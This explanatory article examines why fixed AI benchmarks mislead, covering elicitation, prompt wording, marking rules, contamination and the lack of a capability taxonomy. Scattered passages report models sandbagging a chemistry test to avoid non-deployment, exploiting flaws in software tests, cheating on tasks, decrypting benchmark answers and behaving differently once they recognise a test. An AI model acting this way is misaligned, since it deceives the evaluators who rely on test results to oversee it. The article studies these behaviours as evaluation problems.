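# Limits of predicting AI capabilities from fixed tests: elicitation and the missing capability taxonomy

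## What a fixed test measures, and what elicitation and a capability taxonomy are

A fixed test, or benchmark, is a set list of questions or tasks, with a set scoring rule, that researchers give to many artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that take in a passage called the prompt and continue it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Governments use these scores to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In both cases, people treat the score as a guide to what the model can do outside the test. Two problems make that guide less reliable. Testers may have failed at elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. They also have no agreed capability taxonomy, an organised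 list of the abilities that tests should cover.

### From question to score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for an automated test. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. Testers choose the questions, or items. Software puts each item in a template that adds instructions, such as "answer with a single letter", and sends the result to the model. Testers also fix settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model does before it answers. A scoring program compares the reply with an answer key. Where many answers would be acceptable, a second language model often marks the reply using a rubric that describes what a reply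 must contain to earn each mark.

The score is then usually an average. If each item *i* earns the mark *sᵢ*, the score on *n* items is (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *sₙ*) / *n*. A model that gets 50 of 100 items right scores 50%, with a standard error of about five percentage points, so another model three points ahead may be ahead by chance. Statisticians at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have fitted more elaborate statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, often estimating this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. Running every item several times also reduces the uncertainty, because a model's replies can vary even at temperature zero.

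A test can produce a precise average and still measure the wrong thing. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example that many people cannot name the capital of Laos on demand but can pick it out from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. A multiple-choice test measures the ability to recognise a fact, which is different from the ability to recall it. This is a question of construct validity, which means whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

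### One model, seven scores

A score depends on the model and the test items, but also on the wording of the prompt, any solved examples in it, the scaffold, the inference budget and the scoring rule. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The inference budget is the amount of computation, number of tokens or number of attempts that the model may use on a task.

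Suppose testers give a model 100 puzzles, each with a number as its answer. They start with a bare set-up and change one part at a time, undoing each change before making the next. The figures are invented.

| Set-up | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Bare: the prompt demands a number and nothing else; no examples, no tools, one attempt, exact match | 31 |
| Prompt: the model may write out its working first | 44 |
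| Examples: three solved puzzles precede each question | 38 |
| Scaffold: the model may write and run code | 62 |
| Inference budget: ten attempts, of which one must be right | 55 |
| Scoring rule: "1,000" counts as a match for "1000" | 37 |
| All five changes together | 86 |

Every row uses the same model. The separate gains add up to 81 points, but only 69 points were available, so the gains must overlap. Some of the puzzles that the model solves by running code are ones it would also have solved on a later attempt.

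If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.2, five attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 20% to about 67%. The 20% matters to a patient who wants one reliable answer, and the 67% matters to a hacker, who can see at once whether a break-in has worked.

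Real models show the same dependence. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran recent models on token budgets far above the usual ones. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI concludes that testers should report a curve of score against budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same recommendation and adds that a flat curve is ambiguous, since the test's own rules may have kept the model from using the extra computation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about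 a capability is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited the capability.

### Can, did and would

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, training and computing budget. Performance is what it did in a particular test. Performance can fall short of capability when a model withholds an answer it could give, or when a filter stops the question from reaching it. We can loosely call both a lack of willingness, without implying anything about feelings.

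Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, shows how much this can matter. Anthropic placed automatic filters in front of it to screen prompts for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI scored the model in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, the score was 93.18%, the second-best on the list. When Vals AI counted each blocked question as a failure, the score was 55.56%, in 94th place. Neither score measures Fable 5's own grasp of science, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one marks as wrong questions that Fable 5 never received.

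The model scored low partly because it was so capable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because its own assessments had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic loosened the filters that August, which cut the number of diverted biology queries by about 85% in its own testing. Anyone who repeated the science test afterwards could have got a different score from the same model.

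Other failures of this kind are harder to spot. AISI staff examined 6,390 transcripts of agent tests for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found quality problems including refusals and faulty tool use. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model taking a chemistry test came across a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. The model reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly.

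### Elicitation and bounds

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can reach, through prompting, tools, more computation or further training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several replies, and having groups of model copies criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. Under-elicitation is the error of measuring less than a model can do because the testers' methods are too weak.

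Testers can also make the opposite error. If they adjust their prompts until the score on a particular set of questions stops rising, they may have fitted the prompts to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises splitting the questions into three groups: a handful for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until a final run.

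A harder problem of principle is how to tell whether a prompt revealed an ability or taught one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from arithmetic. A model that can add but not multiply may multiply correctly once the prompt explains in full how to build multiplication out of additions. The distinction matters less to someone worried about misuse, because a criminal could write the same prompt. The effort and skill needed to write it matter more, and some companies base their elicitation on them. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires testers to match their resources to those of the people who might misuse the model.

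A genuine success on a test establishes a lower bound on a model's capability, because it shows that the model can do at least that much. Some successes are not genuine, since models sometimes find the answers online or in files that the testers left behind, and some have seen the questions in training. An upper bound is a level that the model has been shown unable to exceed. Failures do not establish one in the same way, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour cannot establish one at all unless the model cooperates.

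### A skill is not yet a danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, points out that actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters are in place.

The second part of the CSIS series uses a ladder and a gate to separate impressive skills from dangerous ones. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything that helps the actor reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and staff. A model can add rungs, but it is dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on causing the harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges needed to do it. In 2026 researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly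 300, and obtained 16 that worked. This was impressive, but it took expert staff, specially trained models and a laboratory, so the skill helps a well-equipped institute far more than a novice. An evaluation based on this distinction has to specify the harm, the actor and what the actor already has, and then measure what the model adds.

Testers can rarely measure that directly, because the real task can be too dangerous, such as releasing a pathogen to find out whether a model helps. Instead, they use a proxy task, which is safer or simpler than the real one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a widely used example, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The test is hard even for expert virologists, who, with internet access, average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

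However, success on a proxy task, such as writing a plan, may not carry over to doing the work itself. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 participants did practical work in a laboratory, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the full sequence of steps. The laboratory trial did not test the stronger models released since then, so it does not show how much they would help.

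### No agreed definition and no agreed list

In 2024 Anwar and colleagues observed that the field had no settled definition of "capability". Researchers inferred a capability from success on tasks that seemed to require it, so their conclusions depended on which tasks they picked. For instance, different groups had tested whether language models could reason about other people's beliefs and had reached different conclusions using different questions. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) is a philosophical paper on how to define the term.

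Anwar and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to models' abilities having a different "shape" from human ones. GPT-4, then a leading model, counted less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, whereas a person who can count to 100 can also count to 83. Gemini 1.5 learned to translate into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt, which might take a person weeks. These examples undermine the inference that a machine that passes a human exam has the other abilities of a human who passed it. That inference is still tempting, though both models are now long superseded.

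The paper offered three ways to make the word more exact:

- A capability could be a match between the model and a known function over a stated range of inputs, written *f*|_A ≈ *g*. Here *f* is the model, *g* might be addition, and *A* might be the whole numbers. A claim of this kind makes plain where the ability is supposed to hold.
- It could be a mechanism inside the network. A model would then have the capability of addition if some part of it can add, even if that part is seldom active. This would suit safety work, since further training might activate a dormant mechanism, but researchers cannot yet find such mechanisms reliably.
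- It could be a hidden factor of the kind psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on another. Researchers would compare many models over many questions and extract the few factors that account for most of the differences. The factors might not correspond to anything a person would recognise as an ability.

None of the three has become the standard. The International Network's 2026 guidance still tells testers to write their own working definition of what they are measuring.

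It is hard to list capabilities without defining what a capability is. Anwar and colleagues noted that developers already sorted their results under headings such as coding, mathematical reasoning and common sense, but that these headings had little or no theory behind them. Testers could use a sound taxonomy to decide what to test and to see which capabilities have no benchmark. At present, nothing shows them which tests are missing. A taxonomy would also let them compare results. Two benchmarks with different names may measure the same underlying ability, so a model that does well on both gets credit twice, and two benchmarks that share a name may have little in common. Several groups have since proposed lists of capabilities.

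### Why companies and governments rely on tests

Even so, fixed tests are cheap, quick to repeat and the same for every model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but warns that they cannot meet every objective. Before the public uses a model, companies need some evidence to decide whether it is safe to release and which safeguards it needs.

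Governments are in a similar position but have less access. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents AISI's first survey of AI capabilities as a way to put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which the same government commissioned, treats capability tests as one of several layers of protection, alongside the study of possible threats and the reporting of incidents. Countries that regulate AI in very different ways agree that current tests fall short, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The United States has responded in part with more testing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*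 describes a programme that scores models on data their developers have never seen.

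## One exam in many wordings: how prompts change a score

A fixed test gives every model the same questions, but testers choose how to word and format them. They can label the options A to D or 1 to 4, put a colon after "Answer" or leave it out, and ask for a word that "lacks" a letter or one that "excludes" it. A person would need the same knowledge to answer in every case. In early experiments, such choices could change a model's score enormously, and researchers later attributed much of the change to how testers graded the answers.

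### A missing colon

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates layouts for 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. The grammar varies the punctuation after each label, the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering of options, but not the words. For each task they drew ten layouts at random and used the same solved examples in the same order, so only the formatting differed. They then calculated the spread, which is the best layout's accuracy minus the worst's.

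In one task, the model has to classify a short passage by the kind of stereotype it involves: gender, profession, race or religion. Here is one question, with an invented passage, in two of the layouts. The full prompt would also contain instructions and a solved example.

```
passage:My neighbour is an accountant, so he never tells a joke.
 answer:
```

```
passage My neighbour is an accountant, so he never tells a joke.
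 answer
```

Accuracy on this task was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. Random guessing among four labels would get about 25%, so a model tested only with the colons would have appeared to do worse than chance.

Most differences were much smaller. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every test of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. Larger models were also sensitive to layout. With 320 layouts to choose from, the largest LLaMA-2 model had a median spread of 17.1 points. For GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.2.

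Changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion- or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so a tester using either layout alone would have reported a clear winner. No layout was best for every model, so testers can't solve the problem by agreeing on a good one.

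Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the words as well. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand, and kept about 240 wordings per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. For 14 further tasks they used rewordings that other researchers had written by hand after the models' training, so the models could not have seen them before. The whole study covered 20 models and some 6.5 million question-and-prompt combinations. These are some of the most extreme results from tiny edits:

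| Edit to the instruction | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excludes the letter" becomes "lacks the letter" | Flan-T5-large | 54% | 12% |
| The same edit | Flan-T5-XL | 19% | 81% |
| A comma before two possible rhymes becomes a colon | text-davinci-002 | 8% | 85% |
| Quotation marks go round two words whose lengths the model must compare | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4% | 70% |

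The first two models belong to the same family and differ mainly in size, yet the same edit hurt one and helped the other.

To find out how often the order of the models changed, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's *W*. If *m* wordings each rank *n* models, and *Rᵢ* is the sum of the ranks that model *i* receives, then

*W* = 12 Σ(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *R̄* is the average of those sums. *W* is 1 if every wording puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. On ten simple word puzzles it ran from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks it was higher, from 0.63 to 0.87, but one of those tasks had a wording that put the model T0pp first and another that put it ninth out of eleven.

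### Did the model fail, or did the marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of this sensitivity to wording comes from rigid marking. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt wordings, and marked the answers in two ways.

The conventional way to score a multiple-choice test is to look up the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and count the most probable option as its answer, without using a written reply. This can go wrong when the model would have replied in another form. A model about to write "The answer is Paris" may assign tiny probabilities to the letters A, B, C and D, and their order then shows little about whether it can answer the question. The alternative was to let the model write its reply and have a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether the reply meant the same as the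 correct answer. Human markers who checked a sample largely agreed with its decisions.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's small open model Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model marked the answers, Gemma-2 averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across wordings, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On a mathematics benchmark where the conventional software already recognised different ways of writing the same answer, the two methods gave equally stable rankings.

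This objection also applies to the earlier studies. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on two of their three benchmarks. Sclar and colleagues had noticed that the scoring rule mattered. When software matched the start of the reply, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points, against 11% when it compared probabilities. Their headline figures are therefore probably weaker evidence about the models than they seemed at the time.

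Some sensitivity to wording remains even with better marking. On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. In the human check, Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each benchmark and compared a model's answers under all 12 wordings. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. The models ran without randomness, so the changes in wording must have caused the mixed results on the other questions. A model's average score can stay steady despite this, because a change in wording can gain it about as many questions as it loses.

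Rigid marking is also sometimes the right choice. If a hospital's software can read only a single letter, a model that gives the correct answer in a sentence has failed at that job. But this failure doesn't show that the model lacks medical knowledge.

The newest of the seven models came out in April 2025 and is now well behind the leading ones. Evidence from 2026 covers larger changes than punctuation. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark built from art history exams, found that models scoring above 94% on multiple-choice questions could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text, and below 10% when they had to find errors in one. Better marking would not remove gaps like these, because the tasks differ. Prompts can also affect how a model approaches a task. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in its software tests more often than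 any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often this happens.

### Best, average or worst

Both early studies recommend testing many prompts and reporting how the scores are distributed. At the time, companies rarely did this. *POSIX* (2024), which proposed an index of prompt sensitivity, noted that the documents announcing widely used models often did not analyze it.

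Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the best way to summarise a model's scores across wordings as one number depends on what the number is for. On a rhyming task, the model Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best wording and 17% on average. The 74% is relevant to a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product, since they can search for the best wording. Ordinary users each phrase things in their own way, so the average is a better guide to how the model will do for them. For a chatbot that must be both capable and dependable, Mizrahi and colleagues propose multiplying the best score by one minus the gap between best and average. Falcon's combined score is then 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

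The score from the best wording is also the right one for judging danger, because a person who wants to misuse a model can try many prompts and keep the one that works. A low average score therefore offers little protection. The score from the worst wording matters when one bad result is serious and the user can't notice it. Sclar and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies stereotypes, for which they want testers to report the full range of performance that a well-meaning user might encounter.

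The single score a benchmark normally reports may be none of these. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average and maximum scores for four OpenAI models and found that the benchmark's original wording beat the average in 72.5% of cases but fell short of the maximum. Such a score would overstate the performance most users get, though a determined user could still do better.

Finding the best wording is hard because accuracy does not improve steadily as a tester makes one small change after another. Sclar and colleagues found that two changes in a row moved accuracy in the same direction about as often as chance would predict. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models can generate rewordings but cannot tell which will work best, so testers have to try them. To save money, Sclar and colleagues tested each layout on 20 questions at a time and did most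 of their testing on the layouts that looked most promising. A full test of 320 layouts on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 answers, but their method came within one point of the true spread with 51,200.

The highest score found in this way can be too high or too low. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% under each of 240 wordings, and testers try every wording on a separate sample of 100 questions. The best of the 240 scores will be about 64% through luck alone. Retesting the best wording on unseen questions corrects for this. The opposite error is harder to fix. A wording that nobody tried might have produced a higher score, so even the corrected maximum is only a lower bound on what the model can do. When Sclar and colleagues doubled the number of layouts from 10 to 20, they expected the spread to grow by at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

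For dangerous questions, looking for the best single prompt may also be a mistake, because a person can try several. If a model answers only the first half of a test correctly with one wording and only the second half with another, it scores 50% each time, but a person who tries both wordings gets a correct answer to every question. That person still has to recognise which answer is correct, which is easy when the answer is a program they can run and hard when it is laboratory advice.

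### Prompts that reveal the purpose of a test

All these rewordings are supposed to mean the same thing, but some prompts also reveal that the model is taking a test, or what the test is for. Averaging over many wordings does not help if they all look like tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem as a limit of fixed tests and describes monitoring and adversarial audits as further sources of evidence. According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article by the founder of an advisory company, OpenAI reports that each new generation of its models recognises or suspects a test more often than the last. A set-up that seemed real to one model can look staged to its successor. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that inconsistent data or unrealistic replies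 from software tools can be enough to reveal a test.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, found that six models all did worse in safety tests than in real use. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, describes long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared success rates on these tasks with those for similar decisions in real use. The result is the reverse of the obvious worry that models will behave well during tests and badly afterwards. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was checking.

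To find out whether the wrong guesses were causing the failures, they changed what the prompt said about the test. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered the rate. SEIKOURI reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when the prompt described the test as checking whether it respected warnings, and 18% when the prompt described the same test as checking whether it resisted prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to take control of it. A model told that it is being tested on resisting planted instructions might well ignore a genuine warning, which would explain the low score.

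The 74-point difference between the two prompts shows that a low safety score can come from a misunderstanding. The test measured conduct, but capability scores can be affected in the same way, as the chemistry test with the planted note showed. The difference doesn't show how far an ordinary test is from real use, because both prompts state an objective and an ordinary test states none.

Results for another company's model are different. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that offered a tempting way to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the line mentioned behaviour, it may have hinted at the objective as well as revealing that the task was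 a test, which would fit OpenAI's result. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison rests on a single task.

A model can also score higher on a knowledge test by recognising the test. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence of how well the model searches, although it does show some skill at getting round a test.

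Researchers cannot correct a score just by counting how often the model mentions being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have said so less often when it did. Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company found signs that recognition had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers cannot tell which way to adjust its safety scores.

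Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Prompts written by researchers can be narrow or recognisable as tests, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI suggest using real conversations as well. But few ordinary users ask for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, so real conversations are likely to reveal more about everyday behaviour than about rare and dangerous abilities.

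## School arithmetic with new questions: how test examples change a score

Besides rewording old questions, researchers can write new ones of the same kind. A model that has learned the skill should do about as well on the new questions as on the old ones. Researchers have tried this most often with GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, with 7,473 questions for training models and 1,319 for testing them. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%, but the questions had been public for three years, and some models had probably trained on them.

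### A second exam of the same difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write GSM1k, a replacement for GSM8K, without help from any language model. The researchers started with 2,108 problems and discarded those for which a second person got a different answer. They then chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with big numbers.

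Several checks suggested that the two sets were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Among widely used models, the largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about eight percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored about the same on both tests. Phi-2 dropped six points but still solved over half of the new problems, so it could do school arithmetic, though less well than its GSM8K score suggested.

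### The same problem with new names and numbers

At Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. Harder versions had one or two extra clauses that changed the calculation. Another version, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that was supposed to make no difference. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

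| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered scores the most, even for o1-preview, which lost the least among the strong models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total of 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

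Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically. But a model can also score lower on a new set of questions by chance, because it had seen the old ones, or because the new ones test something else.

### Chance in drawing the questions

Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all those the testers might have asked, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 5.5 points, on either side, so the model's accuracy over all such questions could easily be 75% or 85%. If the model then takes a second test with 200 different questions, chance affects both scores, so the gap between them has to exceed about 7.8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

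GSM8K and GSM1k are large enough that a gap of just over three points would be statistically significant for a model scoring about 80%, so chance can't explain a drop of eight points. GSM-Symbolic is harder to interpret because it compares each model with its score on only 100 original questions. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on those, with a margin of error of about 6.4 points, which is larger than its 5.9-point drop.

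ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalysed the published scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, while one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b the same score on the new questions, though they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. It also gives the two versions of Llama3-8b the same score on the new questions. The largest fall and the only significant rise both come from these pairs, so they may be errors in the table.

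Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant, using a test that treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact. In a later version of their paper, they accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. However, the critics' test doesn't account for both sets of questions coming from the same 100 templates. A hard template is hard in both sets, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) accounted for this in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, where they reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in eight.

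Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula also gives error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives an error of zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about 12% of the time.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A larger sample of the same questions does not correct for it. To look for contamination, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probabilities also tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

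The correlation is modest, with exceptions in both directions. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K questions in their training data, but those models' scores dropped very little on GSM1k. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops even though it assigned GSM8K's questions a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned GSM8K's patterns of reasoning indirectly, from a second model that graded its steps. A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by building several versions and releasing the one that scores best.

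A strong model may do well on new questions even if it has seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only model in its family that showed no sign of a lower score on the new questions. Mistral is unlikely to have removed test questions from the training data of that model alone, so the model had probably learned the arithmetic.

GSM1k's makers withheld it to keep it out of training data and promised to publish it by June 2025. Templates can produce new numbers indefinitely, but a model can still learn the 100 underlying problems.

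### When the new questions test something else

The GSM-Symbolic templates often produced larger numbers than those in the original questions. In a published example about toys, the original total was 62, but the template allowed only totals from 100 to 500. An ICLR Blogposts article measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made addition mistakes and estimated that the model would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. If the other templates are similar, larger numbers could account for most of the model's 5.9-point drop in score.

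Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions had larger numbers overall. After they adjusted for this, the change in score was no longer significant for four of their eight affected models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that its trouble was with the arithmetic, not with working out what to do. Both kinds of error matter to someone who wants a bill added up correctly, but only errors in working out what to do are evidence about logical reasoning.

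The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis found a statistically significant drop in all 25 models' scores when irrelevant clauses were added to the questions, but some of those clauses may not have been irrelevant. Apple did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 added a clause to each of 945 questions, and GPT-5.5 judged whether a reasonable person might think it affected the answer. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed large drops like those in the original study. On the 117 questions whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, they lost only zero to two points, which could be chance.

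GPT-4o is one of the models Apple tested, so its recovery cannot be due to better training. The recovery suggests that much of the original drop came from ambiguous questions. However, the filter may also have removed some fair questions. It rejected a clause saying that an item had a different price last month, though a careful reader would normally use today's price. In the Apple study, o1-preview failed to do this. When given current prices, told that prices had been 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now, it took 10% off.

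### Newer models on altered questions

Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, avoided the problem of larger numbers by changing each problem's story and variable names but keeping every number and answer. They made 520 variants of 130 high-school problems and tested 34 models. GPT-5's accuracy went from 97.7% on the originals to 96.9% on the variants, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 96.1% to 96.4%. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model built for mathematics, fell from 75.4% to 63.8%.

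Results from 2026 are similar. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic and found that distracting context caused a collapse in only one of the models tested, the older GPT-4o-mini. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered mathematics problems in 13 ways, including scrambled text and visual encodings. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Some open models fell to zero on the most distorted inputs, but all the models did fairly well when only the words changed.

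The leading models no longer depend much on the names and stories in a school problem. Smaller models can still depend on them, so a result for one group doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

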